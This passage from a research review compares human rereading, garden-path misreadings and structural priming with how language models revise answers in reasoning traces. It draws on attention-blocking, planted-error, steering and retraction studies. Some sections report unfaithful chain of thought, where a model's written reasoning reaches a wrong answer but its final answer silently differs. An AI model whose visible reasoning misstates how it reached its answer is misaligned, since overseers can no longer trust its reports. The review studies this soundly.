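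The results also count against the idea that regressions mainly refresh the memory of related words. That idea predicts that readers will return to words that fit the current word well, as *dog* fits *bone*. But these readers returned to *licked* more often when it fitted badly. Whether readers favour likely errors over unlikely ones is less certain, because the uncertainty ranges for *licked* and *read* overlap considerably. The task may also have encouraged readers to look for mistakes, since they were asked after every sentence whether they had noticed one.

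A next-word predictor can assign *ball* a low probability, but the resulting surprisal doesn't identify *licked* as the source of the problem. To find the source, Clark and colleagues used a different kind of model, which goes back over earlier words and estimates how likely each is to be an error.

### Attention and written rereading

Attention is the closest thing in a transformer to looking at an earlier word. Each layer contains many attention heads. At every token, each head assigns weights that add up to 1 to the current and earlier positions, then combines information from the states at those positions in proportion to the weights. Because this happens at every token, there is no separate event to count as a regression.

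A person who rereads *hunted* can reinterpret it using the words that came later, but a causal model that attends from *ran* back to *hunted* can only retrieve the state it computed before *ran*, and it cannot update that state.

Written rereading removes this limitation by producing new tokens. If a trace copies out the deer sentence, the second *the deer* comes after the first *ran*, so its states can reflect the correct structure from the start. Redoing 4 × 12 in the egg problem likewise creates new states for the calculation. Written rereading is therefore the better analogue of a regression, although a model may also restate a problem out of habit without using the copy.

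A trace also does not necessarily return to the step where it went wrong. *When the Chain Breaks* (2026) describes a 97-step trace that kept recomputing tens, hundreds and thousands digits because an earlier mistake with a borrow had produced impossible values, such as a digit equal to 10. The repeated calculations show where the effects of the mistake appeared, but a reader had to follow the dependencies back to find the borrow.

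### What attention weights show

In *Incremental Comprehension of Garden-Path Sentences by Large Language Models*, Li, Feng and colleagues (2024) made an early attempt to find reanalysis in attention. For each attention head, they subtracted the weight linking *deer* with *hunted* from the weight linking *deer* with *ran*. The difference was positive for some heads in LLaMA-2 and RoBERTa-large, and adding a comma after *hunted* increased it in some heads.

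In a causal model such as LLaMA-2, however, the weight linking *deer* with *hunted* is fixed before the model reads *ran*, so a positive difference can't mean that the old link has weakened. Without the comma, all four models in the experiment still favoured "yes" to "Did the man hunt the deer?" after reading *ran*. A model can evidently attend from the second verb to its subject and still favour the wrong answer. The attention analysis was exploratory and covered only 24 sentences.

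RoBERTa-large is a masked model, which predicts hidden words from the text on both sides, so its states at *the deer* can reflect *ran*. Baitalik and Datta (2026), in *Garden Path Recovery in Causal and Masked Language Models*, compared causal and masked models on 100 garden-path sentences and matched controls. In sentences like the deer example, the missing cue raised surprisal at the disambiguating word by an average of 6.2 in two GPT-2 models, and raised an analogous score by 2.5 in three masked models. The two scales aren't equivalent, but the difference is consistent with masked models' ability to use later words.

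They also measured how far the internal states at the disambiguating word differed between each sentence and its control. Excluding the input layer, the difference peaked in early layers of the masked models and in deeper layers of the causal ones. A model could represent the two sentences differently because one is harder to predict, so this result doesn't show that the layers where the difference peaks repair anything.

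Some attention heads focus on a few earlier sentences in a reasoning trace. In *Thought Anchors*, Bogdan, Macar and colleagues studied 20 traces from a 14-billion-parameter model distilled from R1. They averaged each head's attention weights between pairs of sentences and looked for heads in which sentences far later in the trace attended to the same few earlier ones. These "receiver heads" mostly favoured sentences that stated plans, expressed doubt or checked results, and gave little weight to calculations.

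But the attention a sentence received from these heads correlated at only 0.22 with its effect on later sentences, as measured by resampling. A sentence's position in the trace also affects the attention measure. More fundamentally, an attention weight shows how much of an earlier state a head takes in, but not whether later layers use that information or whether the model could have found it elsewhere.

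### Blocking attention to one sentence

Bogdan and colleagues tested whether later text depends on a sentence by blocking attention to it. They ran a finished trace through the model and recorded the next-token probabilities at each position. They then reran the text while preventing all later tokens from attending to one sentence in any layer or head. At each later position, they calculated the KL divergence between the two sets of probabilities, and averaged the logarithms over each later sentence. Repeating this for each sentence gives a table of how strongly it affects each later one.

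Suppose that the model normally gives "43" a probability of 0.9 and "41" a probability of 0.1, and that blocking a sentence makes them equally likely. The divergence at that token is

0.9 × ln(0.9/0.5) + 0.1 × ln(0.1/0.5) ≈ 0.37

in nats, the unit for natural logarithms. It would be the same if 41 were the right answer, so a large effect doesn't mean that the sentence was helpful.

The text stays fixed during this test, which can hide a sentence's importance. In the egg trace, blocking "Wait, 4 × 12 is 48" would leave the 48 in "48 − 5 = 43", and the model could still get the answer from there. Blocking attention also puts the model in a situation it never encountered in training, so some of the effect may be general disruption. The measure agreed only loosely with resampling, with an average correlation of 0.20 over all pairs of sentences and 0.34 for pairs fewer than five sentences apart.

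One of the traces contains a natural change of answer. The problem is to find how many binary digits the base-16 number 66666 has. The model first calculated 20 bits, from five base-16 digits with four bits each. The correct answer is 19, because the leading 6 is 110 in binary and needs only three bits. The model turned to rechecking its answer in sentence 12 and began converting the number to decimal in sentence 13. The conversion led to 19 bits, and the model noted the conflict with its earlier answer in sentences 43 and 44. In sentence 66, it explained that leading zeros don't count.

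Blocking attention revealed links from sentence 12 to sentences 43 and 66, and from sentence 43 to sentence 65, where the model returned to the discrepancy. The written account of the correction therefore matches some of these links. But the resampled probability of a correct answer had already jumped at sentence 13, some 30 sentences before the model compared the two answers in the trace. The comparison may have helped confirm the new answer, but it came too late to explain why the model started moving toward it. Forced answers did not reveal the importance of sentence 13 at all, presumably because the model had only just begun the conversion.

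This is a single trace that the researchers chose as an illustration, and they did not examine error correction systematically.

### When the same information is in two places

Dalton applied the same technique to his addition problems. He split each trace into spans, such as sentences, headings and bullet points, and gave each span an importance score:

importance of a span = the larger of (a) its greatest average effect on any one later span and (b) its average effect on the final answer

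Both effects are KL divergences per token. Dalton used the maximum because a span can matter for a later step without directly affecting the answer. Spans that applied a carry from an earlier column scored higher in the later versions of Olmo-3-7B-Instruct than in the earliest one. Restatements of the problem scored low in every version. This doesn't mean restating is useless in general, because the model can still read the original problem in the prompt when the copy is blocked.

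A high score also doesn't mean that the model needs the span. In another experiment on 51 problems, Dalton let the models write their own continuations while he kept a span blocked. Blocking the span where the model applied a carry changed the relevant digit about as often as blocking a random span did.

This may be because the carry appears twice in the trace. In the worked addition of 27 and 15, the trace might contain "7 + 5 = 12, write 2 and carry 1", followed by "2 + 1 + 1 (carry) = 4". Blocking only the second statement still lets the model read the carry in the first. Dalton therefore blocked both statements together. In the fully trained version, this changed the relevant digit significantly more often than blocking a random pair of spans. In the early version, the difference was in the same direction but within the range of uncertainty.

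Blocking the pair also disrupted other digits and sometimes kept the model from finishing, so losing the carry doesn't explain the whole effect. Still, the difference between blocking one span and blocking both is a reason to interpret negative results cautiously. If blocking a sentence has no effect, the model may not have used it, or may have gotten the same information from nearby text.

### Planting an error in a trace

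Natural traces have no predefined disambiguation point, but researchers can create one by inserting a mistake. In 2023, Lanham and colleagues added an error to a chain of thought, let the model continue, and checked whether its final answer changed. They took an unchanged answer as a sign that the model had not relied on the reasoning. *Multi-Step Reasoning with Large Language Models, a Survey* (2024) notes that results varied widely and that larger models tended to be less faithful by this test.

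But an answer can also stay the same because the model noticed and corrected the error. Suppose someone inserts "4 × 12 is 46" into a correct reasoning trace for the egg problem. If the model still gives the correct answer, 43, it may have written "Wait, that's 48", solved the problem another way, or carried the error through to 41 and then answered 43 anyway. Only the first is an open correction, but the final answer is the same in all three cases.

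von Recum, Girrbach and Akata (2026), in *Are Reasoning LLMs Robust to Interventions on Their Chain-of-Thought?*, interrupted correct traces from nine reasoning models at five points, from 10% to 90% of the way through. Among other changes, they inserted a wrong step, a false mathematical fact or the beginning of an unrelated train of thought. Each model then continued its own trace eight times. In most conditions, the models reached the right answer in at least five of the eight continuations on nearly all problems. Smaller models recovered less often, and early interventions did more damage than late ones.

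The test made recovery easier in two ways. The researchers kept only problems that every model had solved, and a late intervention left most of a correct solution in the text. At the 90% point, a model may only need to ignore the last step. Recovering from irrelevant or misleading insertions still sometimes made the reasoning more than three times as long.

When a model's first step is wrong, it has no earlier correct work to return to. In *Lost at the Beginning of Reasoning* (2025), researchers slightly altered a correct conclusion and supplied it as the first step, followed by "Alternatively" to prompt a different approach. Accuracy was still substantially lower than with a correct first step.

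*LIFT* (2025) points out that an unnatural inserted step may shift both the later text and the answer, apart from any effect of the error itself. Von Recum and colleagues help control for this with a condition that inserts an ordinary continuation by another model. Another precaution, used in *Language Models can perform Single-Utterance Self-Correction of Perturbed Reasoning* (2025), is to make a small edit to the model's own partial solution, such as changing 1.5 to 15. That study reports the recovery rate as a percentage of the model's success rate without the edit.

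These experiments mostly measure whether a model recovers, not whether it returns to the source of the error as the readers did with *licked*. *RITE* (2026) comes closer by recording whether shopping agents that receive a corrupted value from a tool call the same tool again. A second call would supply fresh information rather than an old internal state. In one case the agent called the tool again and got the correct value, but it overwrote that value later in its reasoning and failed the task.

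### Right answers after wrong reasoning

In *Decoding the Critique Mechanism in Large Reasoning Models*, Phan, Nguyen and colleagues (2026) report cases of silent recovery, where a model's reasoning ends with a wrong answer but its final answer is correct. They had GPT-5 write an arithmetic error for each problem, such as 3 + 4 = 6, and placed it at the start of the tested model's reasoning. They then compared the conclusion of the reasoning with the model's final answer. In one example, the reasoning ended with $20, but the model then gave the correct answer, $18.

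Three models distilled from R1 gave a right answer after wrong reasoning in 55–78% of cases on school mathematics problems and 41–59% on harder competition problems. On the school problems, they corrected the error within the reasoning in fewer than 6% of cases. Qwen3-4B, by contrast, openly corrected 42.7% of its errors on the school problems and 81.9% on the harder ones. It recovered without an open correction in 20.1% of cases on the school problems and 10.8% on the harder ones.

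Phan and colleagues infer that the models detect the error internally while they reason and correct it once the reasoning ends. A simpler possibility is that R1 models redo the arithmetic in the short worked solution they usually write as part of their final response. The correction would then be in the visible text, though not marked as a correction.

The researchers ran two checks for this. In one, they hid the original question, and in the other, they made the response begin with "Based on my thinking above". Some right answers still followed wrong reasoning in both cases. But the reasoning often repeats the numbers in a problem, so a model could recalculate from those, and an opening phrase doesn't prevent that. The pattern also appeared on newly written problems, so memorized answers are an unlikely explanation.

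Dalton's results fit the recalculation account. He used ten addition problems that both the early and final versions of Olmo could solve without reasoning, but for which the early version had written a wrong solution. After reading that solution, the early version repeated the wrong answer on all ten problems, while the final version repeated it on seven and recovered on three. Dalton asked for the answer immediately after the wrong solution, which left little room to redo the sum. Ten problems are too few to settle the matter, and the models and tasks also differed.

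Phan and colleagues found an internal direction that affects recovery from errors. They computed it as the average activation in responses that recovered from an error minus the average in responses that followed correct reasoning. Adding this direction to Qwen3-4B's activations raised its accuracy on the school problems with planted errors from 77% to nearly 90%, while subtracting it lowered accuracy to just above 50%. The direction may make the model better at detecting errors or more inclined to check or recalculate. Either way, the results are evidence that the direction plays a causal role in recovery.

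Yuan, Su and colleagues (2026), in *Hidden Error Awareness in Chain-of-Thought Reasoning*, had less success with a similar idea. Their probe ranked a correct trace above an incorrect one 95% of the time, and 79% of the time from the first reasoning step. A classifier that used only surface features of the text reached 59%. Yet interventions based on the probe's signal did not fix the errors, and the models rated their confidence in wrong traces at 4.55 out of 5, almost as high as their 4.87 for correct ones. The early signal may partly reflect the problem's difficulty, as it did in David's probes, rather than awareness of a particular mistake. Phan and colleagues' planted errors were easier to fix because the models could usually solve the underlying problems.

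*Chain-of-Thought Is Not Explainability* (2026) counts silent correction as unfaithful, since a person who followed the written steps would not reach the model's answer. On Phan and colleagues' unaltered school problems, which had no planted errors, models gave the right answer after only about 5–11% of the traces with wrong conclusions, depending on the model. Comparing this with the rate for planted errors isn't quite fair, because natural errors tend to occur on problems that are difficult for the model.

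A trace can also contain an error that doesn't affect its conclusion. *The Answer Is Not the Argument* (2026) examined 24 traces that contained a reasoning error but ended with the right answer. In eight, the error was in an exploratory branch or the model openly repaired it. Seven errors concerned side claims, and seven were numerical or algebraic slips that didn't affect the answer. Only two undermined the argument for the answer, and in both the model seems to have reached the right answer by luck. The silent corrections that Li, Yang and colleagues counted with the logit lens could include cases where the error was similarly harmless.

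## Structural priming and what remains of an abandoned conclusion

After a reader or a model corrects a mistake, the abandoned analysis can still influence later sentences. This influence is its residue. Psycholinguists measure residue in people through structural priming, speakers' tendency to repeat sentence structures they have just come across.

### Two accounts of structural priming

English speakers can say *The woman gave the man the book* or *The woman gave the book to the man*. In the experiment that Kathryn Bock introduced in 1986, people repeat a sentence with one of these structures and then describe an unrelated picture. They tend to reuse the structure, even though the picture calls for different words. This effect is called structural priming, with the first sentence called the prime and the second the target. Pickering and Branigan (1998), in *The Representation of Verbs*,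 found the same effect when people completed written fragments. It occurred even when the prime and target had different verbs, but was stronger when they shared a verb.

Bock and Griffin (2000), in *The Persistence of Structural Priming*, compare two explanations of structural priming. In the residual activation account, a structure stays active briefly after someone processes it, which makes it easier to choose again. In the learning account, people adjust their expectations after each sentence, and larger prediction errors cause larger adjustments. Priming can survive ten unrelated sentences, which fits learning better than fading activation. Unusual primes also have larger effects, as we would expect if people learn from prediction errors. But the extra boost from repeating a verb disappears quickly, so short-lived memory probably contributes too.

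Both accounts predict that people will repeat the structure of an ordinary prime, but Ding points out that they disagree about garden-path sentences. Residual activation predicts that the reading of *the deer* as the object of *hunted* will carry over to later sentences, especially if the reader was strongly committed to it. Error-driven learning predicts the opposite, because the object reading fails at *ran*, and a reader who learns from that error should expect fewer objects next time.

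### Misreadings that people keep

In *Thematic Roles Assigned along the Garden Path Linger*, Christianson, Hollingworth and colleagues (2001) had students read sentences like *While Bill hunted the deer ran into the woods*, then asked them whether Bill hunted the deer. When the words appeared one at a time, students wrongly answered "yes" 44% of the time, compared with 21% for a control sentence in which Bill hunted a pheasant and the deer ran. When other students read whole sentences at their own pace, the figures fell to 29% and 11%.

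Readers who make this mistake have usually reanalysed the sentence, but only partly. In a second experiment with similar sentences, a new group of students wrongly answered 62% of questions like "Did the man hunt the deer?" but only 12% of questions like "Did the deer run into the woods?" Most of them had given the noun its new role as subject without removing its old role as object.

Some of the wrong answers could still be guesses about what a hunter hunts, so Christianson and colleagues used verbs such as *dressed*, which mean doing something to oneself when they have no object. After sentences like *While Anna dressed the baby spit up on the bed*, 66% of answers were that Anna dressed the baby, compared with 13% when the clauses were in the opposite order. The reordered sentence describes the same events, so this is the best evidence in the study that the misreading itself persists, though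 only 16 people took part in this experiment. The participants were about as confident in their wrong answers as in their right ones.

Longer ambiguous phrases, such as *the deer that was brown and graceful*, also led to more misreadings. This resembles the digging-in effect that Maina-Kilaas and Levy could not reliably find in reading times, although in the first experiment the extra words raised errors about as much in the control sentences as in the plausible garden-path sentences. The later experiments give stronger evidence of digging-in, because length or an early noun made more difference in garden-path sentences than in controls.

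A priming experiment doesn't ask readers about the deer. Van Gompel, Pickering and colleagues (2006), in *The activation of inappropriate analyses in garden-path sentences*, had people read a garden-path sentence and then complete an unrelated fragment, such as *While the nurse washed*. Ding reports that in the first of three experiments, 33.6% of completions gave the verb an object, compared with 29.1% after a version of the sentence with a comma. The difference is small, but it can't come from readers guessing what the man hunted, since the fragment has nothing to do with hunting.

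Researchers disagree about why the first analysis persists. Slattery et al. (2013) list three proposals: that readers don't finish reanalysing the sentence, that they keep a memory of the original structure, and that they keep its meaning. The priming result fits either of the first two. In a language model, researchers can look for the internal states that carry the effect, which they can't do with these readers.

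### Priming in language models

Jumelet, Zuidema and Sinclair (2024), in *Do Language Models Exhibit Human-like Structural Priming Effects?*, measured priming as a difference between two log probabilities:

priming effect = log P(target after a prime with the same structure) − log P(target after a prime with the other structure)

As in people, the effect was larger when the prime was surprising or used its verb in a less usual structure. It was also larger when the prime and target shared words. In people, mostly content words have this effect, but in the models even sharing a preposition made a large difference. When prime and target had no words in common, only 26–38% of the sentences showed priming toward both structures. In the rest, one structure gained at the expense of the other, or neither gained.

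Priming also affects what models write. In *Patterns of Priming in Production*, Pucci, Li and Sinclair (2026) had models from four families finish sentences such as *The student sent the*, and the models used a structure more often when it had appeared in the previous sentence. In *Causal Interventions on Continuous Variables*, Zhou, McCoy and Frank (2026) produced the effect without a prime in the text. They averaged Llama-2-13B's states over sentences with one structure and added the result to its states for an unprimed sentence. From layer 15 of 40 onward, this shifted the model toward that structure. The intervention did not reproduce the stronger priming that unexpected sentences cause, so the added states probably capture only part of what a prime does.

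### Ding's contrast

Each of those primes had one clear structure. Ding used garden-path sentences to test whether a model reuses a structure it has had to give up. The main experiment had five kinds of prime.

| Prime | Example | Role of *the deer* |
|---|---|---|
| Garden path | While the man hunted the deer ran into the woods | First object, then subject |
| Comma | While the man hunted, the deer ran into the woods | Subject |
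| Real object | While the man hunted the deer it ran into the woods | Object |
| Intransitive | While the man slept the deer ran into the woods | Subject |
| Intransitive with comma | While the man slept, the deer ran into the woods | Subject |

After each prime, Ding calculated how probable the model found two ways of starting a new sentence:

L = log P(*While the nurse washed the baby,*) − log P(*While the nurse washed, the baby*)

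Only the comma's position differs. A higher L means a stronger preference for making *the baby* the object of *washed*.

The obvious test is to compare L after the garden path with L after the comma version. But these primes also differ in punctuation, and a model that has just seen a sentence without a comma may leave out the next one. Comparing the garden path with the intransitive version keeps the punctuation the same but changes the verb, and *hunted* may itself make objects more likely. Ding therefore combined four primes:

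A = [L(garden path) − L(intransitive)] − [L(comma) − L(intransitive with comma)]

Suppose, with invented numbers, that L is 1.9 after the garden path, 0.2 after the comma version, 0.6 after the intransitive version and −0.3 after the intransitive version with a comma. The garden path and the comma version differ by 1.7. The two intransitive primes differ by 0.9, even though *the deer* can't be an object in either, so the missing comma probably accounts for 0.9 of the 1.7. The remaining 0.8 is the residue, A. The formula gives the same result: (1.9 − 0.6) − (0.2 + 0.3) = 0.8.

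The prime with a real object provides a scale for the effect. If L is 2.1 after that prime, substituting this value for the garden-path value gives (2.1 − 0.6) − 0.5 = 1.0. The abandoned object would then have 80% of the effect of a real one.

### How large the residue is

Ding tested 24 models with between 124 million and 70 billion parameters, 22 of them in the main experiment. It used 93 sets of primes and followed each prime with 78 to 92 targets that shared no content words with it. The average residue was 0.72 nats, or 76% of the effect of a real object. That roughly doubles the odds of an object reading, so a model that would otherwise treat *the baby* as an object 20% of the time would do so about 34% of the time.

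The residue was positive in all 22 models and clearly above zero in 21. Ding chose the contrast after seeing results from two models, so it was important to test it on new sentences. On 48 sets held back for this test, the residue was again positive in every model, but the median was only 0.36 nats. The median was 1.05 nats on the sentences of Christianson and colleagues, which all 24 models were tested on. The direction of the effect seems secure, but its size depends a lot on the sentences.

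Ding also considered whether a model might learn a narrower habit, such as leaving out commas only after verbs that can take objects. The contrast above wouldn't rule this out, but the prime *While the man hunted they ran into the woods* tests for it, because *they* can't be an object. If the habit explained the whole residue, this prime would raise L as much as the garden path does. The garden path raised L by 0.47 nats more, so about two-thirds of the residue depends on a noun phrase that could have been an object.

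The words *hunted the deer* may also have an effect just because they are adjacent. They are adjacent in *While the man was hunted the deer ran into the woods*, but the grammar rules out *the deer* as the object. This prime left a median of 12% of the garden path's residue, but the share was 45% in Llama-3.1-70B and over half in two 7-billion-parameter Qwen models. In those models, a good part of the residue may come from the short string of words rather than from an analysis of the whole clause.

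### An effect in the opposite direction

L measures which structure a model is likely to produce. Ding's second measure, S, is closer to comprehension. It is the surprisal of *cried* after *While the nurse washed the baby*, with no comma. If the prime still biases the model toward objects, the surprisal of *cried* should be higher.

On average, the garden path hardly changed S. The residue on this measure was 0.05 nats and was negative in some models. Ding explains this as a second effect cancelling the first. When *ran* shows that the deer is not an object, the model adapts and becomes more likely to expect the same structure in the next sentence.

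Two further results fit this explanation. In 21 of 22 models, primes with a more surprising disambiguation left a smaller residue on S, while primes whose verb more strongly suggested an object left a larger one. Ding then changed only how each prime continued after its first part. More surprising continuations reduced the residue in the three models where Ding had predicted this, and had almost no effect in the two where Ding had predicted none. So residual activation and error-driven learning may each describe part of what happens in a language model.

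The evidence for adaptation is less consistent than that for the residue. On the held-out sentences, the predicted link between surprise and S appeared in only 9 of 15 models. It did not appear for a milder kind of garden path, as in *The student forgot the solution was in the back of the book*.

### Which states carry the residue

As the deer example showed earlier, most of the residue comes from the states at *the deer*. When Ding replaced them with the states that the same words have after a comma, 37% of the residue remained on average, though this ranged from 1% to 71% across models.

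The replacement could have reduced the residue just by disturbing the model. To check, Ding replaced the states for *the deer* with states from a copy of the garden-path sentence that followed *It was a quiet morning*. These states come from a different context but still encode the object reading. With them, 70–111% of the residue remained, so the reduction depends on the reading that the states encode.

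Replacing the states from *ran* onward left the average residue on L intact, but nearly doubled it in the two largest models. On S, the residue rose in all nine models. We would expect this if the later states carry the adaptation, because replacing them removes the effect that was counteracting the residue.

A probe on the states at *the deer* classified the phrase as an object or a subject with 96–99% accuracy. But in four of the seven models, pushing the states along the probe's direction reduced the residue no more than random pushes did. The carries in Dalton's addition problems were likewise easy to decode with a probe but hard to control along a single direction.

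### Problems with reusing the human experiments

If Ding had only repeated the human experiment, the result would have been in the wrong direction. Twelve models completed fragments like *While the nurse washed*. Completions with an object were more common after the garden-path prime than after the comma prime in only four models, and less common in seven of the eight Llama and Qwen models. In Llama-3.1-70B, their share was 17.6 percentage points lower after the garden-path prime.

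This happened because the models copied the prime's style. After a garden-path sentence, up to 29% of a model's completions were new garden-path sentences without a comma, in which *washed* has no object. People in the original experiment completed the fragments aloud, so punctuation was not a factor. Excluding these completions made the difference positive in all 12 models. The four-prime contrast, which controls for punctuation, also gave a positive residue in 11 of the 12, averaging 5.0 percentage points.

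Asking questions doesn't measure residue either. Amouyal and colleagues found that language models misread garden-path sentences much as people do, and that even o1-preview, the most accurate model they tested, was right only 78% of the time. In the ten models that could answer Ding's control questions, the correlation between how many wrong answers a sentence caused and how much residue it left was between −0.30 and 0.15. Each measure was consistent with itself, so noise is an unlikely explanation for the low correlations. A model that gives the right answer about the deer may still carry the object reading into its next sentence.

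### Statements that a later sentence corrects

The closest these experiments come to a revised conclusion is a set of 200 short texts with explicit corrections, such as *The meeting is on Thursday. Correction: The meeting is on Monday.* Ding followed each text with *To confirm, the meeting is on* and compared the probabilities the model gave the two days. In the control, the first sentence was *The dinner is on Thursday*, so the word *Thursday* appeared in both conditions.

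In eight of nine models, the log-probability of the withdrawn day relative to the correct day was 0.6 to 2.3 nats higher than in the control. In Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, it was 2.2 nats lower. The control could make the pull toward the withdrawn day look larger than it is, because a model might take *Thursday* to be less likely for the meeting once the dinner is on that day.

Ding describes the eight models as still preferring the corrected value, but a pull of this size doesn't mean that a model gives the wrong day. Suppose Monday leads by 5 nats in the control, which gives it a probability of 99.3% if only the two days count. A pull of 2 nats would reduce its lead to 3 nats and its probability to 95%, so the model would still answer correctly nearly every time, despite the old statement's effect.

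The withdrawn statement also affects the final answer by different routes in different models. When Ding blocked the final answer's attention to the statement, the pull remained in six models. It disappeared in those models when no later token could attend to the statement, so the tokens in between, including the correction itself, must have carried the old value. In Llama-3.1-70B, Qwen2.5-7B and Qwen2.5-32B, blocking only the final answer's attention reduced the pull by about half or eliminated it. Researchers therefore can't assume that an abandoned conclusion influences later text only through the words that first stated it.

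### When models retract an answer

In Ding's texts, somebody else supplies the correction. Yang and Jia (2025), in *When Do LLMs Admit Their Mistakes?*, instead studied whether models withdraw their own wrong answers unprompted. For example, they asked models to name a politician born in New York City. If a model answered "Hillary Clinton", they asked it separately where Clinton was born. They kept the wrong answer for their test only if the model's replies showed that it knew enough to reject it. Then they put the answer back after the original question and let the model continue.

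Three models with 7 or 8 billion parameters retracted between 1.5% and 26% of these wrong answers. Depending on the model and the set of questions, 77–99% of retractions were justified, meaning that the retracted answer was in fact wrong.

Part of the reason models don't retract more answers is that they often stop too soon. Llama3.1-8B ended its response right after the answer 74% of the time on one set of questions. Adding the word "is" after the answer, which forced the model to continue, raised its retraction rate on those questions from 26% to 57%. The same change made no real difference on the other set.

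Yang and Jia also trained a probe on other sets of questions to distinguish right from wrong answers. On their own test, it was poor at identifying right answers but good at predicting which answers the model would retract. They conclude that models usually fail to retract wrong answers because they don't detect the error while writing, not because they detect it and don't report it. They call the probe's reading the model's "belief", which is an interpretation, but the reading does track something that affects the model's behaviour. Steering the model's internal state at the end of the answer toward "wrong" made the models retract over 70% of all answers, and steering it toward "right" brought retractions close to zero.

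However, steering did not make the models better at finding errors. In the version with "is", Llama3.1-8B retracted 97% of its wrong answers when steered toward "wrong", but it retracted right answers at about the same rate, and only half of its retractions were justified.

The researchers then transferred parts of the steered computation into an unsteered model. Changing the information that attention takes from the answer reproduced nearly all of the effect on that set of questions, while changing how much attention the answer received had little effect. This is similar to Ding's finding with *the deer*, in that what a model does later can depend on how it represented a few earlier words.

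Yang and Jia left out reasoning models because those retract often, so the low retraction rates are weak evidence about long reasoning traces. A smaller test that comes closer used Llama3.1-8B's mistakes partway through school mathematics problems. Steering the model toward "wrong" at the token where it made the mistake led it to retract and reach the correct answer in 20% of cases.

### A contrast for an answer dropped in a trace

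Researchers could adapt Ding's contrast to the egg problem, in which Ana buys four boxes of 12 eggs and breaks five. They would need four openings that all contain the number 41.

| | About Ana | About Ben |
|---|---|---|
| Stated as fact | Ana starts with 46 eggs. 46 − 5 = 41, so Ana has 41. | Ben starts with 46 eggs. 46 − 5 = 41, so Ben has 41. |
| Only supposed | If Ana started with 46 eggs, then 46 − 5 = 41, so Ana would have 41. | If Ben started with 46 eggs, then 46 − 5 = 41, so Ben would have 41. |

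Each opening would continue in the same way: "Four boxes of 12 make 48 eggs. 48 − 5 = 43, so Ana has 43." The researchers would then add "To confirm, the number of eggs Ana has is" and measure

M = log P(41) − log P(43)

The residue would be the difference in M between Ana and Ben in the first row, minus the same difference in the second row. Comparing Ana with Ben removes the effect of having just read "41". Subtracting the second row removes the effect of connecting 41 with Ana without concluding that it is her total. Like the comma in the deer sentence, "if" signals in advance that the model should not accept the first reading. A fifth text, in which nobody corrects Ana's 41, would provide the scale.

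None of the priming studies described here ran this test on a reasoning trace. Ding's corrected statements come closest to the first row.

In the version above, the researcher still writes both the error and the correction. To study a model's own change of mind, researchers would need to start with traces in which forced answers or resampling show a switch from 41 to 43. Rewriting such a trace to make the three controls would introduce text the model didn't write, and Macar and colleagues found that handwritten sentences had little effect. Patching may be better because it leaves the text of the trace unchanged. Researchers could replace the states at "41" with those from the "if" version and see whether M falls.

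Counting the model's later mentions of 41 would not work, for much the same reason that the human measure failed in Ding's models. A model that writes "so the answer is 43, not 41" mentions 41 because it has rejected that answer. A model that has just corrected itself may also become more likely to check its next step, which would be a counterpart to adaptation. If this effect depends on surprise, it should be weak in traces the model wrote itself, where corrections are seldom surprising.

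A residue in such an experiment would show that the model had represented 41 as Ana's total and that this representation still influenced later text. It would not show that the switch to 43 was insincere, since in Ding's garden-path sentences the old reading continued to influence the next sentence even though the states after *ran* encoded the corrected structure. A residue also would not prove that the model had ever favoured 41, because statements that an experimenter wrote and then withdrew leave residues too. Researchers would still need a readout from before the correction to establish that.

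## Whether "wait" marks a change of answer

The evidence so far suggests that words like "wait" are a fair sign that a model was unsure at some point in a trace, but a poor guide to where its answer changed. In the egg trace, "Wait" does appear exactly where the answer changes from 41 to 43. If that were typical, researchers could find internal revisions by searching traces for a few words, without access to the model.

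### Word lists and model judges

The simplest way to count stated revisions is to search for phrases. Aneesh, Ibarraran and colleagues (2026), in *Distillation, Self-Training, and the Fragility of Learned Chemical Reasoning*, counted phrases such as "wait", "let me reconsider" and "alternatively" in the traces of Qwen3-8B, a small reasoning model that they trained to predict the products of chemical reactions. Before training, every trace contained at least one such phrase. They then fine-tuned the model on traces from a larger model, Kimi K3, only 11% of which contained one. Afterwards, 13% of Qwen3-8B's traces did. Its accuracy rose from 1.2% to 31.0% during the same fine-tuning, because it also learned chemistry from those traces. A phrase count can therefore reflect the text a model learned from more than how often it changes its mind, and Aneesh and colleagues use theirs only to compare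 conditions.

Word lists also misclassify individual traces. "Alternatively" can introduce a second route to the same answer, and a model can change its answer without using any listed phrase. *The Illusion of Insight in Reasoning Models* uses a stricter test that also requires a material change, which addresses the first problem. Its list covers dozens of cues, including "actually", "misread" and "dead end". GPT-4o is the judge, and an unclear verdict counts as no shift.

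It's hard to say how often this procedure errs, because the checks were small. Volunteers labelled 20 traces, and GPT-4o matched their majority vote on 18. But any two volunteers agreed only 70% of the time on average, so people don't share a clear idea of what counts as a shift. To check for missed shifts, annotators read 100 mathematics traces that contained no listed cue and found no shifts. That result is compatible with a true rate of up to about 3%. The full procedure found shifts in only 2.6% of the same model's mathematics traces, so it could be missing as many as it finds.

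False alarms also matter more when the event is rare. Suppose 2% of traces contain a real shift, and a judge catches all of them but wrongly flags 2% of the others. About half of its flags are then wrong. Checking the judge on 20 traces can't rule out a false-alarm rate that low.

The volunteers and the judge, GPT-4o, also had different instructions. The volunteers' guidelines excluded small arithmetic fixes, while GPT-4o could count the correction of an earlier idea. "Wait, 4 × 12 is 48" is an arithmetic fix, so a volunteer should have marked the egg trace as containing no shift, even though the correction changes the answer. A model that switches from factoring to the quadratic formula changes its method but may get the same roots. By the volunteers' standard, a shift is a change of plan, whether or not the answer changes.

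### How one puzzle distorts the average

*The Illusion of Insight in Reasoning Models* applied this procedure to just over a million traces, most of them from Qwen2.5-1.5B at 20 stages of reinforcement learning. It found shifts in 6.3% of all traces. Among the small model's 723,200 traces, those with a shift were correct 2.57% of the time and the rest 16.44%. These figures combine three very different tasks, so the gap may not mean that reconsidering is usually associated with wrong answers.

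| Task | Traces | With a shift | Accuracy with a shift | Accuracy without | Difference on the same problem |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rush Hour | 320,000 | 14.3% | 0.0% | 0.0% | −0.03 points |
| Mathematics | 320,000 | 2.6% | 14.4% | 32.7% | −8.3 points |
| Cryptic crosswords | 83,200 | 1.2% | 20.1% | 9.6% | +3.3 points |

The last column comes from a regression that compares traces of the same problem and adjusts for temperature.

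The model almost never solved Rush Hour, a sliding-block puzzle, and about 83% of the shifts occurred in that task. The pooled accuracy of traces with a shift therefore mostly reflects accuracy on Rush Hour. Even if shifts had made no difference within any of the three tasks, traces with a shift would have been correct only 5.2% of the time, so the mix of tasks alone accounts for about four-fifths of the 13.9-point gap.

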